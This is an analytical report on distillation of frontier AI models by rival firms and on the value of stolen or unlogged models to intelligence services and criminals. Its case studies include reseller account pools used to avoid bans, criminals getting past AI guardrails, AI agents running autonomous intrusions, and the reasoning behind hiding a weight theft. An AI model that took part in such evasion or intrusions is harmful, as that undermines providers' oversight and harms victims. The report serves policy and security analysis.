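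Providers usually hide a language model's probabilities, so developers who distil it use its text output. They send it many prompts, save the answers and train their own model to make each answer more likely when it gets the same prompt. One answer reveals little about the original model's probabilities, but thousands of answers to similar prompts show which words it tends to choose and how often. Toner describes producing synthetic training data this way as a common use of distillation today.

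The teacher can also score the student's answers during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours those that score well. A developer can ask the teacher to write out its reasoning step by step, so the student learns a method as well as a result.

Distillation is not illicit in itself. AI companies distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, and Toner notes that they largely accept academics distilling their models for research that does not produce a commercial competitor. The dispute is about rivals who distil models through accounts they are not allowed to have.

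### The accusations against Chinese companies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. The companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
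|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, harmless rewordings of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched almost half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

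Anthropic doesn't sell to Chinese companies, so the ones running the distillation campaigns bought access from resellers. The resellers spread their customers' requests across large pools of fraudulent accounts and replace the accounts that Anthropic bans. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The three campaigns averaged roughly 700 exchanges per account, which might not look suspicious for a single customer. Anthropic found the campaigns by noticing that many accounts were sending variations of the same narrow prompts.

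On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made a broader accusation in a joint advisory. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. The agencies also described resellers and pools of paid accounts, and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement".

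US officials judged that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* summarised their view as being that Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. This is a much weaker claim than that the state ran the campaigns, and it also means that any services with access to the resulting models could benefit without having planned anything.

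China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory the next day as groundless and without legal basis. Its spokesperson said that distillation was common practice and that some US companies had disclosed distilling large numbers of Chinese models. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also complained that some US companies' user agreements contained overly broad geographic restrictions, as Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* reported. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning credited China's progress to self-reliance.

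DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. Moonshot declined to comment to the news agency AFP.

The ministry had a point about double standards, but its comparison is incomplete. A company that distils an open-weight Chinese model uses something its developer published for others to run, whereas Anthropic's complaint is about fraudulent accounts in a country it refuses to serve. In its statement, the ministry mostly argued that distillation is legitimate, and it offered no evidence that the six companies had not done it. The evidence that they did comes from their competitors and a rival government, neither of which has published the underlying records. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and that other companies in some cases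 saw the same activity on their own systems. This makes it likely that the campaigns took place, though outsiders can't check their size.

### What a distilled model keeps and loses

Whoever holds a distilled model can keep using it without being logged or cut off, just as with a stolen copy. If its developer publishes the weights, everyone else can too. Some of what a thief would gain from a frontier model therefore reaches the public through distillation a few months later.

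The provider can't record how a finished student model is used, but it can record the requests used to train it. The developer has to send millions of them, and they show which abilities it wants. Anthropic could see that DeepSeek wanted step-by-step reasoning and that MiniMax wanted coding. An intelligence service that distilled a model for its own purposes would reveal its interests in the same way. Someone who steals the weights never has to send the provider any requests.

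Distillation also needs far more resources than downloading a model. The developer must first have a good student model, as well as the chips and staff to train it. This suits an AI company and perhaps a state, but a criminal group would find it easier to wait for somebody to publish a distilled model.

The student learns the behaviour shown in its training data. Two models can give the same answers to every prompt in the data and still differ elsewhere, so the student may fail on problems missing from the data. Training on the teacher's text also does not copy the teacher's filters. Anthropic thinks distilled models are unlikely to keep its safeguards, and AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits or carry out attacks. The K3 finding does not prove that distillation removed safeguards, because Moonshot may not have trained K3 to refuse.

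Distillation probably works worst for the abilities that providers guard most closely. Fable 5's classifiers block or reroute most requests to break into systems, so a student model gets few good examples of hacking to learn from. That could help explain why Kimi K3 is much better at ordinary coding than at offensive hacking, and distillation is a possible reason for the gap according to The Decoder's report. A stolen copy of a model would include the guarded abilities in full.

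### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

Anthropic says that the rapid progress of the three companies it named depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The US agencies argue that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of the data it got through distillation. They also accused Moonshot of distilling 18 US models, including Fable 5, for its Kimi K2 and K3 models.

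The last claim shows how hard it is to tell how much of a model's ability came from another model's answers. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and was offline for most of that month, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, so Moonshot had only a few weeks to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them. Those answers could have improved the final stages of training, but they can hardly account for most of what K3 can do. Moonshot had much longer to collect answers from older models.

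The number of distilled tokens alone doesn't show how much distillation improves a model. Developers train a large model on trillions of tokens, so even billions of distilled tokens are a small fraction of the total. But developers usually use distilled answers late in training, to teach a model that already knows a great deal how to reason or use tools. A small amount of well-chosen data can change behaviour a lot at that stage, so a small share of the tokens could account for a large share of the improvement.

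Just Security also asked how much capability the campaigns transferred, but there is no public measurement of this. The accused developers know best but have good reasons not to say. Distillation probably saved them time and money in developing reasoning and coding capabilities, but it is unknown whether they would otherwise be months or years further behind.

### Making answers less useful for training

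Providers can respond by finding the accounts or by making the answers less useful. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect requests meant to extract reasoning. It also checks identities more strictly for some types of account and shares signs of distillation with other companies. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026. Some providers also hide the model's full reasoning and show only the result. Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning from its answers, and DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with hidden reasoning too.

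The US agencies advised providers to go further and give suspected distillers answers that are usable individually but less useful in bulk for training another model. A provider could limit how deeply its model reasons, vary how it reaches correct answers, make its style inconsistent, or switch the account to a weaker model without telling the user. The agencies also suggested differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's output. More noise makes the model harder to copy but makes its answers less accurate for everyone who gets them.

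Silent changes are riskier for honest customers than refusals, because customers who are refused know that something is wrong. One of the agencies' warning signs is use around the clock without human pauses, but a legitimate company's automated agents can also run that way overnight. If a hospital's software triggered the same alarm, its staff might unknowingly rely on weaker answers. Fable 5 avoids this problem by notifying users when it reroutes a request. The agencies asked providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but ordinary customers would not be told.

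If these measures work, Chinese models trained after the autumn of 2026 should fall further behind. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro shows no such effect yet, although Moonshot may have collected much of its training data earlier. Tom's Hardware assumes in its nine-month estimate that the defences will slow Chinese developers. The United States tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, so a wider gap would not show how much distillation had contributed.

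## What is lasting, unobserved use worth to an intelligence service?

A distilled model is private once its training is finished, as is a free model run on one's own machines. Intelligence services have more reason than most users to want that privacy, because a leaked question can do damage well beyond the person who asked it.

### What a service has to lose

The questions a service asks a model reveal what it is trying to learn, as Anthropic's logs of the Russian hackers' work on Ukrainian drones showed. The risk is greater in work with human sources. If an officer uses a foreign chatbot to translate messages from an informant inside a ministry, the provider receives the informant's words, possibly with enough detail to identify the informant.

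Many operations also run for years, which gives a provider many chances to notice one. On 26 August 2026, the US Justice Department seized the domains behind a scanning platform and a relay for hiding traffic, both built by a group of Chinese contractors that the FBI calls QTFY. The group operated from May 2018 to June 2026, according to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026). It worked for a Nanjing company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. If, for illustration, a provider had a 2 percent chance each month of spotting such a group among its customers, the chance of spotting it at least once over eight years would be about 86 percent ($1 - 0.98^{96} \approx 0.86$).

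When one operation is exposed, others can fail too. Once a target learns how a service got in, it closes that route and looks for the same signs elsewhere. Spies call what they lose this way "sources and methods". In 2017 the New York Times reported that China had killed at least a dozen CIA informants between 2010 and 2012. American officials disagreed about whether a traitor had exposed the informants or China had broken into the system the CIA used to communicate with them.

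Using a foreign provider adds a risk that the service cannot measure, because the service does not know what the provider's government can see. Governments have misjudged this risk before. For decades, more than 120 countries bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. In 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and had rigged many of its machines so that the agencies could read the buyers' messages.

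By this argument, a service should keep its sensitive work off foreign companies' computers, but it needn't steal a model to do so, since freely available weights would also keep the work private.

### Private copies for American agencies

American agencies do not want their secrets on an AI provider's ordinary servers, even when the provider is American. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had spent 18 months building a GPT-4 service for US intelligence agencies on a network cut off from the internet. The model could read the agencies' files but did not learn from them, so one user's secrets could not turn up in another's answers. GPT-4 was 14 months old by then but still close to the best available. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put the weights of one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons.

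The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to the court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). LLMBase reported that Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, told a court that the company's staff cannot log into the department's systems, switch Claude off remotely or change how it behaves. He said any update needs approval from both the government and the cloud company.

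This arrangement removes most of the exposure described above but delays new versions, so the agencies that chose it evidently thought privacy was worth some loss of ability. A foreign service can't buy the same arrangement from an American company. It can get something similar by using open weights, with a lag of some months instead of a wait for approval.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

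A vendor has some influence over its model even on a closed network, and in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over the extent of that influence. Anthropic had refused to give up its position on the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

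The government argued that a vendor with its own views could fail the military in combat. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The Department of War worried that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

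Anthropic answered in an April filing to the federal appeals court in Washington that it could not manipulate Claude on classified networks, Newsday (2026) reported. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company also said that it could not see how the military used the model, that it had no "kill switch", and that the Pentagon could test each model before deploying it.

The courts split because the government had used two laws. In August a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the designation made under a law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the administrative record behind the government's actions "slim". On 25 September the appeals court in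 Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The second law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, and the majority read it as requiring no bad intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November.

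By the time of the September ruling, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority relied instead on the facts that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. It also cited the refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved them. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and it gave him the benefit of the doubt on national security, so the ruling is weak evidence that training would delay a real operation.

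A closed network therefore protects a military customer from logging and remote shutdown, but not from the vendor's contract terms or the refusals trained into the model. Anthropic also objected to a possible operation, so it had heard something about it, with or without logs. The holder of a stolen copy has no contract and can train the refusals out. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also train out its refusals, so the dispute is a stronger reason to use open weights than to steal a model.

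### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Israel's Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence service, lost access to some of the commercial cloud services it used. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that the Israeli army was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls by civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a review. On 25 September it cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security.

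Microsoft did this without reading any of the unit's files. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had looked only at its own business records, such as financial statements and internal messages. Those records supported parts of the Guardian's story by showing how much storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from accessing. Zero data retention would not have protected the unit, because the evidence against it came from Microsoft's business records and the Guardian's sources.

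The cut-off may have done little damage. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. The publicity probably hurt the unit more, because anyone who used a phone in the West Bank could now read how much of their speech the army kept.

The Guardian and the magazine +972 reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200 had also trained its own language model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, much of it from intercepted conversations. But the unit still stored the recordings on Microsoft's servers. One of the world's most capable services evidently decided that cheap storage on that scale was worth the risk, perhaps because Israel is a close American ally. A Chinese or Iranian service would have less reason to trust Microsoft.

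### China's armed forces and open weights

Chinese military researchers have used open-weight models, including Llama 2, from the American company Meta. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutions including the army's Academy of Military Science had built ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool, on Llama 2. They trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta pointed out that its licence forbade military use, but it had no way to enforce this against people who already had the weights.

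In October 2025, after reviewing research papers, patents and procurement records, Reuters reported that about a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies that year mentioned DeepSeek. It also found an armoured vehicle whose state-owned maker said the vehicle used DeepSeek's model. Tenders and sales claims are not evidence that these systems work in the field, but the tenders show that Chinese military buyers now name a domestic model when they ask for AI. Using such a model does not expose them to a foreign provider, and they did not have to steal it.

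### State hackers and free models

The Taiwanese security company TeamT5 reported in August 2026 that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since handing routine work to AI. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes that work as mundane tasks and the development of advanced malware. The groups mostly used DeepSeek and other open models. In one case, according to Lee, the models generated exploit code and collected a thousand internet addresses. TeamT5's chief analyst called DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails".

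TeamT5 compared the groups' activity before and after they adopted AI, so the increase may have other causes, such as more staff or new orders from Beijing. The company also counts only the attacks it detects, and it could not always tell which model a group had used, as OODA Loop noted. It is still plausible that AI contributed to the increase, since TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) also found AI in more stages of state-aligned intrusions in the first half of the year.

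The Israeli company Dream reported the other widely discussed case. In early July 2026, a tool built from two open-source frameworks ran up to eight AI agents for four days against the government of an Asian country. The agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They then targeted the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Dream would not name the country, but Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* explains that the tool's internal messages were in simplified characters, which are used in mainland China, and the stolen data was in traditional characters, which are used in Taiwan. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion.

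Dream did not attribute the attack to a particular group, as OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* noted. It also could not determine which model had run the attack, so it had no provider to ask for help. When investigators know that an attacker used Claude or ChatGPT, they can ask the provider, which may find the account, its payment details and the attacker's other victims.

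Lee, who works on technology and Asian geopolitics at the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that this is becoming normal. American providers publish reports on the hackers they catch, while the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal use of their products. He thinks this makes attacks that use Chinese models harder to trace and stop.

He is right about what a victim can find out, but his argument covers two different arrangements. A hacker who runs DeepSeek's weights on a private machine leaves no log with any provider, while one who uses DeepSeek's website leaves a log in China that the Chinese government can probably read. A Russian or North Korean service might mind that a great deal. A Chinese service has little reason to, so a domestic provider already offers it much of the secrecy it would get from a stolen American model.

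Operations can also be discovered without an AI provider's logs. Dream obtained the tool's own messages, and the Justice Department took down QTFY's platforms. Neither published account relied on an AI provider's records. A covert copy would protect its holder from only one of the ways operations are discovered.

### Why do state hackers still use American models?

State hackers use Claude despite the logs, which suggests that logs are less dangerous to an intelligence service than the argument implies. The Chinese group GTG-1002 ran its campaign through Claude, and the group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard did much the same. The OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), an entry in its register of AI incidents, lists Claude Code and ChatGPT beside DeepSeek among the tools the hackers used.

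After a tip from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks Russian mercenaries, Anthropic also found a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who used Claude to run a propaganda operation at a local radio station. It traced him to an influence organisation that Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken over in late 2023. He had Claude score staff members' articles, recommend whom to dismiss and draft contracts that required staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia. Anthropic could then see from its records how the operation managed its people.

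Better capability is one explanation for such choices, and it fits the hacking cases best. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in September 2025, when open-weight models were worse at hacking than they became the following summer. In June 2026 the security company Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for "frontier-like" security work, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). According to another Lawfare article, an unskilled hacker who automated his attacks with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer. If capability were the main reason, state hackers should have been moving to free models during 2026, and TeamT5's findings suggest that many were. Capability doesn't explain the choice made by the man in Bangui, because a free model could have written his employment contracts.

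The use of contractors explains other cases. As far as anyone knows, the two students in Changsha were not intelligence officers, and Anthropic found that their group broke into Chinese organisations as well as scouting foreign governments. Estonia's cyber authority, RIA, observes in *Cyber menu 2025* that official attributions increasingly name the Chinese companies that facilitate attacks instead of a single hacking group. A government that buys from such companies can deny involvement when one is caught. The contractor also chooses the tools, and it has less to lose than its client if a provider reads the logs, so it may pick the most convenient model. This explanation fits Midnight Blizzard poorly, because Western governments regard that group as part of Russian intelligence.

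For Midnight Blizzard, the more likely reason is that it tolerates exposure. Security companies have written about the group for years, and it has kept operating. In 2026 it also had AI agents that checked whether security products had detected its malware and rewrote the code until they no longer did. Replacing exposed hacking tools used to take months of work. If a model can do most of that work, exposure does less harm to the group and secrecy matters less. But exposure can also reveal a group's targets, which it can't rewrite as it does its code. Ukraine's drone makers, for example, now know which of their products Russia was studying.

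These cases are good evidence that some state-linked groups accept the risk of being logged, but they provide very little evidence about the most careful services, which are also the ones with the resources for an OC5 operation.

### Are stolen weights like secret software flaws?

Intelligence services have long experience with zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker does not know about and so has not patched. A service that finds one can use it until somebody else discovers it. Stolen weights look similar, because the holder of either has something useful without the owner's knowledge, and both lose value over time.

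RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) measures how long zero-days stay secret, using more than 200 exploits that a private group of researchers had collected between 2002 and 2016. On average, the flaws stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter became known within about a year and a half, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In any one year, outsiders independently found roughly 6 percent of the flaws in a stockpile.

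A stolen model loses its advantage much faster than a zero-day. If open-weight models match it after four to seven months, the average zero-day lasts about twelve to twenty times as long as the model's lead. The model's decline is also easier to predict, because anyone can follow the scores of new open-weight models, while Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic of a flaw that indicated whether it would last.

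Stolen weights differ most from a zero-day in what happens after discovery. The US National Security Agency had reportedly used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years when it learned that somebody had stolen its exploit, known as EternalBlue. It warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017, and the exploit stopped working on every computer that installed the patch. A developer that learns its model has been stolen cannot disable the thief's copy. Using a zero-day also risks exposing it, because the attack code has to run on the victim's machine, where somebody may find it. A service can query a stolen model for months without sending anything outside its own building.

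A stolen model that is soon outdated can also find software flaws that stay useful for years. The Changsha group had Claude search the software of network appliances and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a single month. Suppose a service found twelve real ones with a stolen model, and that flaws come to light at a constant rate and stay secret for 6.9 years on average, RAND's figure. About half of the twelve would still be secret after five years, long after free models had overtaken the one that found them. This is probably the best reason for a service to want a frontier model for even a few months.

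But the 6.9-year average dates from when people did the searching. Defenders now use the same kind of model on the same software, and a flaw that one model can find, another can find too. If this cut the average life to one year, fewer than one flaw in a hundred would last five years. The value of the stockpile therefore depends on how quickly defenders search with their own models, and nobody has published a new measurement of how long zero-days survive.

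### Keeping the theft secret

Intelligence services are probably interested in the developers' networks. China-linked hackers accounted for more than 58 percent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies, according to a CrowdStrike report summarised in eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026). CrowdStrike thinks AI capabilities are a likely target. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) cites a report in which the company Gladstone AI said that China's intelligence capabilities probably already gave it access to weights. Neither document identifies a stolen frontier model, and the alarming reading suits Arnold's argument for military-style protection of AI laboratories.

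A service that did steal a model's weights would have strong reasons to hide the theft. The most important is that its route into the developer's network may be worth more than any single model, because a copy becomes outdated within months and the route lets the service steal each new version. If the developer learns of the theft, it will look for the route and close it, and the developer's government can respond with sanctions or indictments.

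The need for secrecy rules out most ways to profit from the copy. Selling the weights to another government would mean relying on its staff to keep quiet and its network to keep intruders out. Publishing the weights or offering the copy as a public chatbot could let the owner recognise the model, and publishing would also give it to every rival. Even giving it to a domestic AI company is risky, because the company would have to explain to its engineers where the model came from.

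Secrecy also limits how widely the service can use the copy. Each additional office or field unit that gets it adds people who might talk and machines that an enemy might capture. Britain faced the same problem in the Second World War, when it read much of the German military's encrypted radio traffic. It restricted the decrypted messages to a small circle. Before attacking a convoy it had learned of from them, it often sent an aircraft to be seen overhead, so that the Germans would think the aircraft had found the convoy. Britain kept the secret until the 1970s, but to protect it, it sometimes did not act on what it knew.

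A service with a stolen model would face a milder version of this choice. It could give the stolen model to a few trusted teams working on the hardest targets and give everyone else a free model, which needs no hiding. If one of those teams were caught, investigators might not recognise which model it had used, just as Dream could not name the model in the Taiwan attack. They would be more likely to suspect a stolen model if the attack needed abilities that no free model had at the time, but those are also the only tasks for which the service needed to steal one.

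## What is lasting, unobserved use worth to criminals?

Most criminals have less to hide from a provider than an intelligence service does. They want money, usually within days or weeks, and they expect to lose identities and tools. A fraudster who loses an account can buy another the same day, whereas a spy agency may need years to replace an exposed informant. Criminals also have smaller budgets. RAND puts well-known criminal groups in its class OC3, with up to $1 million for an operation, and few own the data-centre chips needed to run a frontier model.

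### What criminals do with AI

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a hacker, labelled GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data and then demanded money to keep it private. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude looked for vulnerable systems, collected passwords and sorted the stolen files. It also analysed victims' finances to suggest how much to demand. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000, and victims had 48 to 72 hours to pay.

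Anthropic banned the attacker's accounts, started building a classifier for this kind of activity and passed technical details to partners. But the attacker already had the files and could threaten to publish them without AI. Anthropic reports no arrest and does not say whether anybody paid. The classifier probably hindered the attacker more than the ban did, because it also checks any account opened later.

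A ban disrupts a criminal more if they depend on the model. The same report describes someone in Britain who sold ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller had advertised since at least January 2025, asked $400 to $1,200 for each product and seemed unable to write or repair the software without Claude. Anthropic's ban cut off that help, but customers kept what they had bought, and the seller could turn to another company's model.

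In October 2024, a North Korean group that infects software developers through fake job offers opened four Claude accounts. Anthropic's automated systems immediately banned two of them, and the group abandoned the others without sending any requests. Its campaign continued without Claude, and outside researchers counted more than 140 victims. Losing access to Claude may have slowed the group, but it's impossible to tell by how much.

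Some attacks end before a provider can react. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a case, investigated by Google, in which a suspected criminal used an AI coding chatbot to steal thousands of login credentials in under six hours. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, expects criminals to favour attacks that are too fast for defenders to respond to. A provider's log may help investigators afterwards, but this attacker needed the chatbot only for those few hours.

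Much of the other criminal use is ordinary office work. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) summarises OpenAI cases that include romance scams and fake legal services. OpenAI earlier described a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that used AI to make its existing work faster and less error-prone. Free models can already write convincing scam messages, so these groups would gain almost nothing from a stolen frontier model.

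Groups that look for unknown software flaws have more use for a stolen model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a widely used administration tool, and the criminals planned to use it against many targets at once. Google warned the tool's maker and may have prevented the attack. Google judged that a model had helped because of the code's style, which included an invented severity score, but it did not think the model was Gemini.

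In 2023 the ransomware group Clop used one previously unknown flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to steal data from thousands of organisations. Coveware, a company that negotiates with extortionists, estimated that Clop would earn $75 million to $100 million from the attack. A group with that income could afford to run a private frontier model, and a few months of finding flaws before defenders did might repay the cost.

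### The market in stolen access

Most criminals who want to use a frontier model can do so much more cheaply through somebody else's account than by stealing the weights. Infostealer malware copies saved passwords and login tokens from infected computers, and criminals sell the stolen data in bulk. Help Net Security's *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners* (2026) describes a shop whose prices start at $0.25. The shop offered data from a Canadian eye clinic's computer for $10 and from a computer in a defence contractor's household for $9. The security company Hudson Rock confirmed that some of the data was real but not that anyone had bought it.

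Some of these logins give access to AI. The identity-management company Okta examined data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and found thousands of login tokens that still worked, along with several dozen API keys. Many of the tokens were for general Google, Microsoft or Amazon accounts rather than AI services. Chavanne (2026) reports in *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert* that Okta saw AI access on sale at 70 to 90 percent below the normal price.

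Google's researchers found access to AI models sold on the dark web at discounts of up to 97 percent, according to a Financial Times interview with Hultquist summarised in IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026). At that rate, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers replace an account for free if the provider bans it, so the buyer hardly notices the ban. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that average prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, which suggests that demand is rising faster than supply.

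When criminals use stolen API access, the account's owner often gets the bill. Antipov's *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (2026) describes hackers who sold unlimited AI use for $60 while their victim was charged almost $1 million. Jagran's *अब डेटा नहीं, AI की चाबी चुरा रहे साइबर अपराधी* cites a CrowdStrike case in which attackers sent about 200,000 requests through a company's AI access in the first two minutes. An attacker could not run a long, quiet operation this way, but a reseller who expects to lose the key soon has little reason to be careful.

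A private copy of a frontier model would cost far more to run. If eight chips were enough, renting them at $3 an hour each would cost about $17,000 a month. Some attackers avoid the rent by breaking into companies' cloud servers and running their own models there. Google saw one intruder order powerful chips at a victim's expense. Anyone who ran stolen frontier weights this way would save money but risk the victim's investigators finding the weights.

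The sellers of Xanthorox, an underground chatbot made for crime, advertised it as private and self-hosted, but it relied on commercial products, including Google's Gemini, according to Cloud Wars. The advertisement suggests that some criminals will pay for privacy. Xanthorox's customers did not get it, because a provider could still see the requests and cut off the service.

WormGPT, which became well known in 2023, was reportedly built on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks found newer services under the same name that ran on xAI's Grok and on an open-weight model from Mistral. A buyer can therefore learn very little from the name about who can read the requests. Sophos' *AI in the underground* surveys similar offers on English-language criminal markets in 2026 and warns that its researchers did not check the sellers' claims.

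The services' own records are a risk too. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a breach of WormGPT exposed about 19,000 users. A configuration mistake let Okta's researchers watch nearly 900 active users of a reseller called Poison Claude. A criminal who avoids Anthropic's logs by using a reseller still leaves records with the reseller, which probably protects them less well.

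Criminals can avoid logging and bans by downloading an open-weight model. Versions modified to remove refusals are free, and smaller ones can run on a single good computer. Pogorelec reports that the security company Bitsight found growing interest in such models on the criminal forums it studied between February and August 2026, because they keep no logs and nobody can ban their users. Bitsight also found an autonomous hacking tool on sale that ran on stolen API keys, so interest in open-weight models has not ended the trade in access to frontier models.

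### What do logs cost a criminal?

Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 shows how far a provider can get in identifying criminal users. Members of the group collected login credentials that customers had exposed online, then used them to enter the customers' AI accounts. They got around the safeguards and sold the access with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities, according to Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025). Microsoft sued in December 2024 without knowing the defendants' names.

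In February 2025 Microsoft named four people, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses them of supplying the software, websites and stolen credentials that made the scheme work. It also lists seven defendants who had only used the service, none of them by name. Microsoft knew four of the seven by their online aliases and could place the other three in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark.

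The group had generated thousands of harmful images, so the seven users were probably a small part of the total, though the complaint does not give the number of users. It links the named suppliers to websites and public code repositories, so Microsoft may have found them partly through what they published. Microsoft could also tell from its records that three of the users had not made any forbidden images.

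Being named harms some people more than others. A court in Virginia can do little to a defendant who stays in Iran. Microsoft also identified a person in Illinois but dropped its claims against them to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* reports that another member lived in Florida. The investigation could send these two to prison, so a criminal's home country probably matters more than how long a provider keeps its logs.

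Chats with a model have also become evidence in ordinary criminal cases. In October 2025, US prosecutors charged a man with starting the fire that became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. They cited an image of a burning city that he had made with ChatGPT and that investigators found on his devices. A private model would not have hidden this evidence, because its chats would also have been on his devices.

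Payments often put an extortionist at greater risk than prompt logs do. In 2021, after Colonial Pipeline paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin, US investigators traced the payment and seized 63.7 bitcoin. Investigators can trace payments whichever model the attacker used, so hiding the prompts removes only part of the risk. Most cybercriminals are never identified or live where the police cannot easily reach them, and their continued use of commercial AI suggests that they accept the risk of being logged.

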